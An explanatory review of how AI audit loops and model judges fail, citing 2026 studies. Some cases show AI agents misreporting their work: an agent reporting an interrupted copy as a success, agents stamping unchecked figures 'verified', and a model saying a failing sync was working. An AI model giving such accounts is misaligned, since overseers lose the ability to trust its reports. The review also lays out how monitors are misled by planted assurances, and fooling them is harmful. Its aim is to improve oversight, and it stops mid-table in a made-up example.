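In an audit loop, an invented finding would usually lead to a verdict of stop rather than continue. The worker would look for something that isn't in the paper while the planted errors stayed there. Parekh and colleagues propose a simple defence: search the source document for the exact words of each finding, and discard the finding if they are absent. This would remove the inventions, but it could also create false approvals, because the search can show that a finding is false but not that the auditor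 read the document. In four of the six large batches, the model found none of the 24 planted defects. After the search, the list of findings for such a batch could be empty, and a loop that treats an empty list as a clean result would approve all eight papers.

### Errors stored as verdicts

Sometimes the audit fails completely and the surrounding program supplies the verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a loop Wahi built to improve a model judge, which rated the quality of computer code from 1 to 5. A second model kept rewriting the judge's instructions, and the loop adopted whichever version produced ratings closest to a set of reference ratings.

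One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge returned prose without ratings. The program could not read the replies, so it entered a 3 for every quality the judge was supposed to rate. The original judge had often given 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 happened to be closer to the average reference rating. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the broken instructions as an improvement.

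The neutral-looking default of 3 acted as an approval here because the loop compared averages. The case is one incident in a builder's account of his own system, and most of the reference ratings came from a model that the team had calibrated on human ratings. Neither limitation affects the main point, since the winning version contained no judgement of the code.

A smaller mistake in reading replies can have much the same effect. In the first trial run for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the program recorded 190 answers as correct, 10 as retracted and none as incorrect, because it matched the word "correct" inside "incorrect". The researchers noticed the fault only because the count implied perfect initial accuracy on general-knowledge questions, which was impossible for such a small model. With a stronger model, they might have accepted the count as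 a good result. The repaired program looks for whole words and tests for "incorrect" first.

Researchers also deliberately handle unreadable replies in different ways. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how requirements survive when one agent hands work to another, treats an unreadable reply from the model judge as no objection. It states this rule and counts such replies separately. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instead scores unreadable replies as failures, although the choice made no difference to its results.

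How much the choice matters depends on how often replies are unreadable and whether this is related to the fault. Suppose a share *u* of replies is unreadable whether or not the work is faulty, and the program treats each one as "continue". An auditor that would otherwise have a miss rate of *m* then has a miss rate of

*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), fewer than 3% of each judge's replies lacked a readable score. At 3%, a miss rate of 10% would rise to 12.7%, which many operators could tolerate. But the share of unreadable replies can be higher. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), one judge produced readable replies in nearly every setting but often failed to do so when it had to reason step by step in Greek. In Wahi's loop, the rewritten instructions raised the share to 100%, at which the formula gives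 a miss rate of 100% however good the judge had been.

Counting unreadable replies does not catch every failure, because some judges in the same non-English study returned replies that were correctly formatted but empty. A program that searches such a reply for a list of problems will find no formatting error and no problems.

When a check runs out of time, its result depends on how the timeout is recorded. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checking programs written by language models. On one software task, the program written by the model Kimi K3 judged nine of 15 cases correctly and timed out on the other six, of which one was sound and five were faulty. Recording the timeouts as passes would produce five false approvals, while recording them as failures would produce one false rejection and five correct ones, though the program had not reached a verdict on any of them. The benchmark reports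 timeouts separately from wrong decisions, so readers can see that the program did not finish.

Leaving missing verdicts out of an average hides them too. In the tests for *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, the judge refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer was. The program averaged the remaining four, and the original report did not show that the other two were unscored.

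A check can also give credit for work that the worker failed to produce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, compared 42 models over 9,218 runs and removed 143 positive scores that the evidence from the runs did not support. These scores were typically for empty outputs, runs in which the agent did nothing of substance, or runs that lacked a required file. There may have been more, because the 143 include only cases that a set of warning rules flagged and a second model judge confirmed.

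A check can also wrongly reject work, as happened in a proof-search system discussed later, which stored errors as rejections. Bhardwaj and colleagues came close to publishing such a mistake. When they ran four loops with agents from several companies, one agent failed every attempt on every loop, while the others succeeded at the first try. The agent could not do the work because the team had started it without permission to write files. It also saved its output in a different folder from the one the check examined. The log entries were the same as those for an agent that had tried four times and failed.

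## How does a worker's false claim become the auditor's evidence?

An audit can fail even when a model judge closely reads the material it is given. That material usually includes the worker's own account of what it did, and the judge may treat this account as an observation of the work.

### How a statement turns into an observation

When an agent asks a video generator for a clip, its log may show "status: success" because the generator returned a file. The line is accurate, but it gives no information about what the file contains. An auditor makes an error if it treats the line as evidence that the clip meets the request.

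The weight a worker's statement deserves depends on how likely the worker is to make it when the work is sound and how likely when the work is faulty. Let *r* be the first probability divided by the second. Reading the statement should multiply the auditor's odds that the work is sound by *r*. If a worker reports success after every run, as the agent in Park and Choi's experiment did, *r* is 1 and the report should not change the auditor's opinion.

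Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, makes a similar distinction for agents that generate videos. Text from the agent's plan is the same whether the clip turned out well or badly, so it can make a judge readier to accept clips in general but can't help it tell bad clips from good ones. Text from a checker that has looked at the clip is informative to the extent that the checker is accurate.

An auditor often can't tell whether a text is raw evidence or someone's account of it. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), researchers made four faulty versions of each of six sound dossiers of evidence about computer networks. One of the four alterations presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a device. Two model judges accepted all 24 faulty dossiers. A rule-based checker rejected all 24, but the researchers had written its rules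 for these four faults.

The warning that a claim is unverified can also disappear before the claim reaches the auditor. Hu found in *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) that agents often drop this warning when they summarise or store a claim for other agents, and that its absence makes some monitors much more likely to approve risky actions.

The record sometimes lacks the decisive evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that if the record omits the final state of the work, the auditor can judge only what the agent recorded. Some designs therefore require evidence from outside the record. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the auditor still receives the worker's report but must support its conclusions with what it finds in the working environment.

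### Deleting one clause from a report

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) isolated the effect of a worker's stated conclusion by removing it and leaving the rest of the report unchanged. The experiment simulated a supply chain with six steps, from the certification of raw materials to a shop's intake of goods. A separate agent handled each step and filed a report on it, without seeing the other agents' reports. In the faulty runs, Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. An auditor running on a different model then read all the reports and the documents from the start of the process, and named the step where the fault had entered.

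An agent that raised an alarm filed a report in this form:

```
ESCALATED. Anomaly type: <type>. Suspected origin: step <N>. Report: <free text>
```

The "Suspected origin" clause holds the agent's guess about where the fault came from. Arslan deleted that clause and reran the same cases with the same auditor, a mid-sized model called Qwen3-30B. In a separate condition, the auditor read the raw documents instead of the reports. The table shows how often the auditor named the right step.

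| Model running the agents | Did any agent name the true step? | Reports with the clause | Reports without it | Raw documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

The auditor's score of 4.1% is worse than the 20% it would get by ignoring the reports and picking one of the five possible steps at random. It followed the agents to the wrong answer. In 94.4% of the cases where all the GPT-4.1 Mini agents were wrong, the auditor chose a step that one of them had named. After the deletion, it did so in 3.4%.

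When a document was missing, the GPT-4.1 Mini agents attributed the fault to the first step 95% of the time, regardless of where it had entered. Their guesses therefore deserved little weight, but the auditor treated them as findings.

Removing the clause also has a cost, because a correct guess helps. With GPT-4.1 Mini agents, the deletion gained 41.2 percentage points when the guesses were wrong and lost 14.7 when one was right. If a share *q* of the cases has only wrong guesses, the net change in points is

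41.2*q* − 14.7(1 − *q*),

which is positive when *q* is above about 26%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the corresponding threshold is about 25%. The actual shares were 59.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and about 27% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so deleting the clause helped a good deal in the first case and made almost no difference in the second. An operator could estimate *q* on test cases before deciding what the auditor should see, but the gain and the loss also vary with the auditor and the setting.

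Arslan repeated the test with two stronger auditors on samples of about 200 cases each. Where no agent had named the true step, the results were:

| Auditor | Model running the agents | With the clause | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% |

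GPT-5 without the clause did worse than the mid-sized Qwen model, which had reached 45.2% and 35.4%. Arslan concludes that greater capability did not bring greater independence. That is true of GPT-5, but Claude Sonnet 5 beat the Qwen model with both groups of agents, so the results from these two strong auditors don't settle whether capability helps. Where an agent had guessed correctly, deletion lowered the two strong auditors' scores by 30.0 and 17.5 points with GPT-4.1 Mini agents, but by only 4.5 and 1.5 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, and the last two losses could be chance.

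The basic effect seems solid, although Arslan had not planned the deletion when the study began, and the study did not support the hypothesis it was designed to test, about shared responsibility in longer chains. Arslan did plan the tests with stronger auditors and a second simulated setting before those data came in. In the second setting, a chain of software suppliers, accuracy after wrong guesses rose from 6.8% to 54.5% with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and from 11.5% to 72.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, with no clear loss after correct guesses.

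Naming the source of a known fault is a different task from deciding whether work may continue. In a further test that came closer to that decision, Arslan told the Qwen auditor that there might be no fault and that reporting none could be correct. In fault-free runs where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. In 7,996 fault-free runs where every agent had stayed silent, it never reported a fault.

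Arslan takes this as evidence that the auditor passes on the agents' alarms and rarely raises its own. The false alarms it endorsed support the first claim. But the 7,996 silent verdicts were all correct, so they can't show that the auditor would have missed a real fault that nobody had reported. The paper gives no separate figure for false approvals of that kind. The auditor detected only about 40% of faulty runs overall, and the faulty runs probably include many in which the agents had noticed nothing.

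A false claim can also come from the auditor's own instructions. An earlier version of its prompt stated that someone had introduced a fault. With that prompt, the auditor reported faults in 62.3% of the silent sound runs with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and in 83.3% of those with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Arslan discarded these results because of this mistake in the set-up, but an operator could easily make the same one.

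### A failed clip that never goes back for repair

Xu's experiment is closer to a working audit loop, because the verdict decides whether the agent has to try again. It started with 36 computer-generated clips that a person had labelled as failures. Each was supposed to show two events, and the second was missing. One of the requests in the collection shows how a clip moves through the loop:

1. The user asks for a video of a woman who picks up a red mug and then drinks from it.
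2. The agent writes both events into its plan, which becomes part of the log.
3. The generator returns a clip in which the woman picks up the mug, holds it and looks out of the window. The log now contains the plan and "status: success".
4. The judge receives frames from the clip and the log, and decides whether the woman drinks.
5. If the judge says no, the agent can generate a new clip and the judge looks again, for up to four rounds.
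6. If the judge says yes, the loop ends and the user gets a video in which nobody drinks.

The first judge was an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). It accepted 26 of the 36 failed clips on first review. The log contained no record of anyone checking for the second event. The agent repaired the other ten clips, so the loop reported a pass rate of 100%, compared with 28% according to the human labels.

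The agent did not try to deceive the judge. In one version of the experiment, a language model could choose between generating a new clip, adding narration and asking for another check. It generated a new clip all 13 times it had a choice. It had no such choice for the 26 accepted clips, because they were never returned to it. If the judge accepts a share *a* of the failed clips on the first check, no method of repair can bring the true pass rate above 1 − *a*. The agent can reach that ceiling only if the judge accepts no faulty replacements later, and it did not reach it in the runs below.

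The table compares judges and inputs for an agent that generates a new clip after every rejection. The last column is the average number of new clips per case.

| Judge | What it saw | Failed clips accepted at first look | Pass rate according to the judge | Pass rate according to human labels | New clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Frames and log | 72% | 100% | 28% | 0.36 |
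| 8 billion parameters | Frames only | 14% | 100% | 86% | 1.11 |
| 32 billion parameters | Frames and log | 25% | 97% | 75% | 1.00 |
| 32 billion parameters | Frames, log and the smaller model's verdict | 69% | 100% | 31% | 0.50 |
| 32 billion parameters | Frames only | 8% | 94% | 92% | 1.53 |

A plan and a success message misled the larger judge much less than the smaller one. The larger judge lost most of this advantage when the log also contained a verdict from the smaller model, as it would in a system that runs the smaller model first and the larger one at the end. Its rate of false approvals rose from 25% to 69%.

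Xu calculates from these figures that the larger judge accepted the smaller model's claim 92% of the time. The baseline for this calculation is the 8% of failed clips that the larger judge accepts on the frames alone, so the 92% also includes the effect of the plan and the success message. Using 25% as the baseline instead gives about 82%, which is still very high.

The calculation also works only if the smaller model passed about 72% of the failed clips, its rate when it read the log itself. So the log misled the smaller model, whose verdict then misled the larger one. If the smaller model had seen only frames, it would have passed 14% of the failed clips, and far fewer false verdicts would have entered the log.

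Xu's remedy is to give the judge only the evidence that can settle the question. The judge sees the frames, with any text in them blurred, for "Does she drink?" and the log for "Did the agent write a plan first?" Under this rule, the true pass rate rose to 86% with the smaller judge and 92% with the larger one. The cost of generating clips tripled for the smaller judge because the agent now had to repair failures that the judge had previously passed. Accuracy on four questions about the agent's procedure changed little, falling at most from 93% to 89%.

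Telling the judge to ignore the text worked less well. In a separate test, 59 failed clips came with a log containing the false claim that a check had found both events. Three open judges accepted 78% to 90% of these clips, compared with 7% to 19% when there was no text. When instructed to rely only on the frames, they accepted 41% to 63%. The 32-billion-parameter judge also made the opposite error, rejecting all 50 correct clips when the log described a different second event from the one in the frames.

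The same logs hardly affected several commercial models. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 12% of the failed clips without text and 14% with the false log. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 did not change, although Claude Opus 5 saw only ten failed clips because of budget limits. The commercial models were tested only in the single-look tests, not in the repair loop. Xu suggests that the open models learned in training to trust tool logs, but the experiment did not examine any model's training.

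Text influences the judge most when the visual evidence is nearly balanced. Xu describes the judge as forming a score *v* from the frames, then adding a shift *w* caused by the text. This changes its chance of accepting the clip from σ(*v*) to σ(*v* + *w*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). A shift of 4 raises the chance from 12% to 88% when the score is −2, but only from 0.03% to 1.8% when the score is −8. These numbers are invented, but the results fit the pattern. On real videos that plainly showed a different action, a false supporting log raised wrongful acceptance by at most 20 points. The weakness therefore matters most for work that is almost right, which is also where an operator most needs an audit.

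The study is small and has a single author. Its repair loop is a simulation that draws replacement clips from a labelled pool, and all the judges in it came from one family of models. The percentages could change a lot in other settings, but the limit on repairs holds for any loop in which acceptance is final.

### Which false notes do auditors check?

Some auditors do question what they read, and whether the text reassures or warns them can matter a lot. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with models that look for security flaws in code. Each model received a function and notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The functions came in pairs, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired.

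Liu and Gao used two kinds of false note. They attached false assurances to flawed functions, stating that a missing safety check was there and citing a line number. They attached false alarms to repaired functions, stating that an existing safety check was missing or did not protect the code. The model was given the whole function and could have refuted either kind of note by reading the code. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so that the mere presence of a note could not explain the result.

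When given false assurances, the model deepseek-chat found 64% of 83 flawed functions, down from 75% with true notes. False alarms had the opposite of the intended effect, raising the share of 67 repaired functions that the model correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Apparently, a warning led it to inspect the line in question, where it found the safety check, while an assurance gave it no reason to look.

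Accuracy alone can hide this pattern, because a model that calls nearly everything flawed will catch most flaws whatever the notes contain. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in its own direction:

*A* = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true notes)].

The first bracket uses flawed functions and the second uses repaired ones. A positive *A* means that false assurances had a stronger effect than false alarms. After developing the measure on four model configurations, Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction and tested seven new models. The average *A* was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven. False assurances significantly reduced the detection of flaws in four of these models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy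 in any of the eleven configurations.

The exceptions don't identify a kind of model that is safe to trust. The seventh new model, kimi-k2.6, called most functions flawed with or without false notes, so neither false assurances nor false alarms changed its verdicts much. Another, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms and seemed immune at first, but its detection rate fell by 11 points in a later test on new functions.

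To test whether the models had failed to check for the error or were unable to detect it, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each note separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually detect the error when it checked. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so some of its success against false alarms may come from a general tendency to reject warnings. Confirming that a check is absent is also harder than confirming that one is present, since the model has to search the code and find nothing.

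A separate check of this kind was also part of the only remedy that still worked when tested on new material. One call to the model checked every note against the code, and the auditor then saw which notes the code contradicted. Under false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify looked even better at first, with detection rising from 64% to 82%, but on new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could also be chance.

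Assurances, such as a statement that the tests pass or that the data are complete, are dangerous in an audit loop because they are easily accepted. A worker trying to move on mostly offers assurances, and an auditor that accepts them gives a continue verdict.

### When a warning is more persuasive than an assurance

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse pattern. The judges had tools for inspecting finished work, including databases, files and code. The researchers falsely told them, in one added sentence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident conclusion. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without the sentence. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success.

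In one case, the judge queried a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had moved to their new place, and then failed the work because the expert had failed it. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes for the two Claude models that served as judges, the model investigated, reached the right conclusion and then gave it up. Asking the judge to look more carefully would not help much in such cases, because it had already found the answer.

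All these experiments left the work unchanged and altered only the text about it, but the auditors were in quite different positions:

| Study | Source of the false claim | What else the auditor could examine | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arslan | Agents along the chain | Documents from the start of the process | Blaming the wrong step |
| Xu | The worker's log | Frames from the clip | Approving a failed clip |
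| Liu and Gao | An analysis tool | The complete function | Clearing flawed code |
| Brown and colleagues | A supposed expert | The finished work, through tools | Failing correct work |

These differences may explain why false alarms failed in one study and succeeded in two others. An alarm in Liu and Gao's experiment concerned one named operation, so a model could refute it by finding the safety check. The expert in Brown and colleagues' experiment reported that "some" requirements were unmet without naming any, so no single observation could prove the expert wrong. Arslan's auditor did not have the later documents, so it had little to check an alarm against. This explanation remains a guess because no experiment has varied only how specific an alarm is.

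The source and position of the claim also matter. The commercial models in Xu's test ignored a false log, while the Claude judges in Brown and colleagues' test deferred to a supposed expert. Brown and colleagues' sentence had roughly half the effect when it appeared in the middle of the worker's recorded steps rather than in the judge's instructions. Their highest rates therefore probably overstate what a worker can do with its own log, and apply more directly to loops whose designers paste an earlier reviewer's opinion into the auditor's prompt.

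## How do summaries and shared memory carry an error past later audits?

A false claim that gets past one audit can still be in the record at the next. In context compaction, the program running an agent replaces the older part of its history with a summary so that the agent can work for longer than its context window allows. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long runs, with agent systems triggering it well before the window is full. Files, notes and shared memory also carry information from one session to the next. If the auditor starts from the same material as the agent, it receives any false claim in it, and the evidence against that claim may be gone.

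### What a summary loses and what it adds

Compaction happens repeatedly in a long run. In a simplified form of the notation that Min and Chen (2026) use in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, a compressor *C* takes the previous summary *M*ₜ₋₁ and the history since then, *H*ₜ, and writes a new summary:

*M*ₜ = *C*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *H*ₜ).

The agent continues from the original task, its latest exchange with its tools, and the new summary, *M*ₜ. This summary is the agent's only record of *H*ₜ and the starting point for the next summary. A detail that the compressor leaves out is lost unless someone looks it up elsewhere, while an invented detail is carried into the next round with the true ones.

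Some loss is unavoidable if the summary has a fixed size. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to remember a series of coin tosses. A series of *n* tosses has 2ⁿ possible results, but a summary of *B* bits can distinguish only 2ᴮ of them, so the agent can't tell all the results apart once *n* is larger than *B*.

In practice, the losses are large. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. Twelve recent models each compressed the history of a partly finished task to about a tenth of its length, and the agent tried to finish from the summary. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5. Some of the failures may be due to a step limit, which gave the agent only as many further steps as one successful run had needed.

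Some summaries also presented an open hypothesis as settled. This happened in 56.7% of the failures where the agent stopped early and 46.0% of those where it ran out of steps. An agent that reads such a summary has little reason to keep investigating the hypothesis.

The damage from compaction depended on where earlier results were stored. In search tasks, where the findings existed only in the history, the success rate fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In coding tasks, the success rate rose from 64.0% to 86.1% with the same change in timing, partly because the agent could still read the finished code in the repository. An auditor can read the code there too if it opens the repository.

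Summaries also contain material that was never in the history. Of 29 compaction prompts that Min and Chen collected from widely used agent systems, 21 ask for decisions or next steps, so the model writing the summary has to reason about the task as well as record it. Min and Chen examined 26,881 entries from 667 summaries and found no source for 17.9% of them in the tool outputs or the previous summary. For lists of remaining work, the share was 67.7%. These figures are upper limits, because the model that searched for sources tended to miss some.

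Min and Chen describe a user who asked an agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to an instruction to send the list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific summary entry. No tool output supported 22 of these entries, and three others contradicted a tool output. Language models annotated the runs, which came from only ten scenarios.

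Entries without a source were correct about as often as entries with one (90.6% versus 92.2%). The compressor put about four unsupported decisions and to-dos into each summary, but only 20.5% of them reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later.

Any given invented claim will therefore probably disappear. But one that survives becomes harder to challenge, because the previous summary also counts as a source in Min and Chen's test. An auditor that used the same rule could question an invented claim when it first appeared and accept it from then on. The rule is hard to avoid when the original history is no longer available.

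### How a killed process became a confirmed result

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) traces a single false claim through several sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 11 July 2026, the agent was running a script that sent a series of queries to an outside service and was supposed to save the replies in a file. The paper gives this sequence of events:

1. The first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal.
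2. A time limit killed the script before it could save its results. The script ended with exit code 143, which means that it had received a termination signal.
3. Claude Code compacted the session. The summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with specific values, and did not mention that the script had been killed.
4. A new session, running on a different version of the model, read the summary and treated both results as confirmed.
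5. The paper's author mentioned the results in a separate chat with Claude, which also accepted them.
6. An inspection of the output file found 11 failed queries and no successful ones.

The mismatch between the summary and the file shows that the later sessions relied on results that nobody had saved. If the script stopped before saving anything, the 11 failures in the file must have come from another run or an earlier save, and the paper doesn't explain which. The replies to A1 and A2 may also have been real, in which case the summary was right that the queries had succeeded and wrong only in implying that the results were available.

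The paper describes three more failures from the same two days as structurally identical. In one, a database synchronisation had been failing silently for 20 days while the model reported that the system was working. In these cases the model also relied on what was in its context, but the paper does not trace any of them to a summary. The paper gives instructions for reproducing the main failure but does not report how often they succeed. The incident shows that compaction can turn an interrupted run into a confirmed result, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

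Any later session could have read the output file, but the summary gave no reason to open it because it didn't mention that the script had ended with code 143.

### How memory drops the source of a claim

*Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that prose summaries erase provenance, the record of where a claim came from, and that errors can't be detected from the compacted text alone. The same problem affects the short notes, often a single sentence each, that agents store for later tasks.

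*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that placed the same claim in two versions of a conversation. In one, the user made the claim, and in the other it came from a source that had no authority to settle the matter, such as an outside report. A language model taking notes might write "The user lives in Seattle" in both cases. The experiment tested seven language models, each with seven sets of instructions for writing notes, most of them based on widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave claims from unauthorised sources more authority than those sources had. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of those claims.

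On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority when they were stored in memory. Only 26.0% were stored at all, so this happened to about two thirds of the stored claims.

When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep a claim, the notes overstated its authority in 55.8% of cases. The rate fell to 9.9% when they also asked for the speaker, the degree of certainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim. The models still stored nearly as many claims as before, so lack of space does not seem to be the main reason for the overstatement. A language model classified the notes, and the researchers constructed the conversations for the test, so the rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

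A note can also change the claim itself. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked 400 notes that models had written about long conversations and found that 17% to 21% lacked adequate support in the conversation up to that point. A model can combine two true facts into a false note by adding a connection between them. For example, it might write that a user moved to Boston for a new job when the user did move there and start a new job, but moved for another reason. A model can also record a plan as something already done.

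Liu and Zhao tested three models as checkers of notes before storage, and the models still let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported notes. Rejecting every note that its own citations don't support would also discard many supported notes, because nearly 60% of the notes with inadequate citations had support elsewhere in the conversation. Other models supplied the reference labels for this study. An auditor that sees only the stored note has less evidence than these checkers, which could read parts of the original conversation.

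### Refutations that turned into lemmas

In the cases so far, the worker's side of the loop produced the error, but an auditor's output can also add errors to the record. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searches for proofs about an open problem in error-correcting codes. In this problem, two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and mathematicians want to know what share of the communication can be erased before the message is lost. For the codes in question, they have narrowed the answer to between 3/5 and 2/3. No software can check the system's informal proofs, so language models judge them.

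One model, the prover, writes a proof, and a coordinator decides whether it is presented as complete. If it is, reviewers running on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro examine it, and all three must approve. Another model extracts lemmas (small proved statements) from the proofs and the reviews. The lemmas go into a library that provers can search, including provers in other runs. Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, each with a different model as the prover. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total.

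Twelve proofs reached the reviewers, who approved none of them. In ten cases, the Claude reviewer returned nothing the program could read or the request to it failed, and the program stored each failure as a rejection. Because approval had to be unanimous, no proof could have passed in those ten cases, however good, and the stored result looked the same as a genuine rejection by all three reviewers. A successful run ended when a proof was approved, so the broken reviewer also kept the search going.

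However, the fault probably didn't change any outcome. The GPT reviewer rejected all twelve proofs, so none could have been approved unanimously even if the Claude reviewer had worked. The Gemini reviewer approved three proofs, each of which claimed that the answer was 2/3. With Gemini as its only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution to the open problem three times. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that using different models as reviewers was essential. But no expert has judged the three proofs, and because the GPT reviewer rejected every proof, its rejections don't show that it can recognise a bad one.

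The rejections also affected the library. By the end of the three runs, the system had added 93 lemmas, 24 of which came from reviews of rejected proofs. One of them states that balancing *p* with 1/2 − *p*/8 gives *p* = 4/9, not 5/8. The review used this correct arithmetic to show that a proof had gone wrong, but in the library it looks like an established result about the codes. The model that extracted lemmas was told to keep only what the source both stated and proved, and this statement met that condition. Its connection to the problem depended on an equation from a rejected argument, but the library entry did not mention that dependence.

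When provers consulted the library, 174 of the 1,469 answers they received (11.8%) cited at least one lemma from a review. All but six of those 174 went to the run with GPT-5.4 as the prover. No proof in that run had ever reached the reviewers, so the review lemmas cited there must have come from the other runs.

These figures measure exposure but not harm, because Xu and colleagues did not compare provers that could see the lemmas with provers that couldn't. Some of the lemmas were also true but trivial. The other 69 lemmas came from proofs that nobody had approved either, so lemmas from reviews are not necessarily less reliable. The system did resist made-up proofs. In a test, eight proofs that the prover had been told to make up yielded an average of 0.25 lemmas each, compared with 3.82 for genuine attempts. The designers had guarded against false claims by the prover but had not considered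 what the reviewers might add.

### Two copies that confirmed each other

Agents can also make a false claim look better supported every time they handle it. Failure-First, an AI safety research project, published a post-mortem of an error in its own records. Its agents shared a file of official figures, including the number of test results that a language model had graded. The figures were badly wrong:

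| | Recorded as verified | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Graded results | 17,311 | 10,944 |
| Ungraded results | 220 | 6,342 |
| Total | 17,531 | 17,286 |

According to the post-mortem, an early session queried the database and entered a count. Later agents copied the figure and described it as "verified" or "corrected". They also renewed the "Last verified" date at the top of the file without running a new query. In at least one case, an agent verified the file by comparing it with a second shared document that had taken its number from the first, so the two were bound to agree. A person discovered the error by querying the database.

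The post-mortem does not establish how the wrong number arose. The recorded total was only 1.4% too high, so a rough check would not have revealed a problem. The claimed number of graded results is within 25 of the true total, which suggests that an early agent may have counted all the results instead of only the graded ones. This is a guess, but it would explain how a real query could have produced a false figure.

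Failure-First blames the structure of the workflow, in which agents were told to work efficiently and nothing forced them to query the database before changing the date. This is plausible, but the project did not test whether different instructions would have changed the agents' behavior. In a later policy brief, Failure-First treats its findings as an indication from one case and makes no claim about how common the problem is.

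The date was especially misleading because it marked an event that had not happened. An auditor might reasonably have doubted an old figure, but the renewed date made it look recent.

### What happens when an auditor notices the gap?

Some auditors do detect that their evidence is incomplete. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) prepared 60 cases based on complaints about financial companies. Each case had a complete version and three damaged ones, in which the evidence had lost detail through compression, lacked required parts or contained conflicting information. The model GLM-5.2 made a decision on each version, audited that decision, and then could try to resolve any problem in an escalation stage.

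The audit stage detected the damage in all 141 of its readable replies on damaged cases, but six of those replies included a false assurance. The escalation stage gave readable replies for 112 damaged cases and recovered none of them.

The perfect detection score warrants some caution because the scores came from the model's own output, with no outside judge, and the original prompts are not public. If the prompts made the damage obvious, the auditor had an easy task. The zero for recovery is less surprising than it sounds, since a model can't restore missing facts by thinking about them, and Rahman did not test whether fetching more evidence or asking a person would have helped. The study did not measure whether the model safely declined to decide, so the 112 cases should not be counted as 112 false approvals.

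The program could read 52% of audit replies when the evidence was complete and between 68% and 88% when it was damaged. The increase was clear for compressed and conflicting evidence, but could be due to chance when parts of the evidence were missing. A loop that checked only whether the replies were readable would have recorded an improvement while the evidence got worse.

### One invented claim through four cycles

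These mechanisms can combine. In a made-up example, an agent has to copy 10,000 customer addresses from an old database to a new one. After each cycle, an auditor reads the summary of earlier work and the log of the latest cycle but does not query either database.

In the first cycle, the script prints "4,000 addresses copied", but a time limit kills it before it saves anything. The agent reports success. The table shows what happens to that claim afterward.

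| Cycle | What the agents do | What the audit sees | Addresses claimed | Addresses in the new database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report the interrupted copy as a success | The printed message and exit code 143 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 2 | Compact the history, then copy 3,000 more addresses correctly | A summary with no exit code, and a sound log for the new copy | 7,000 | 3,000 |
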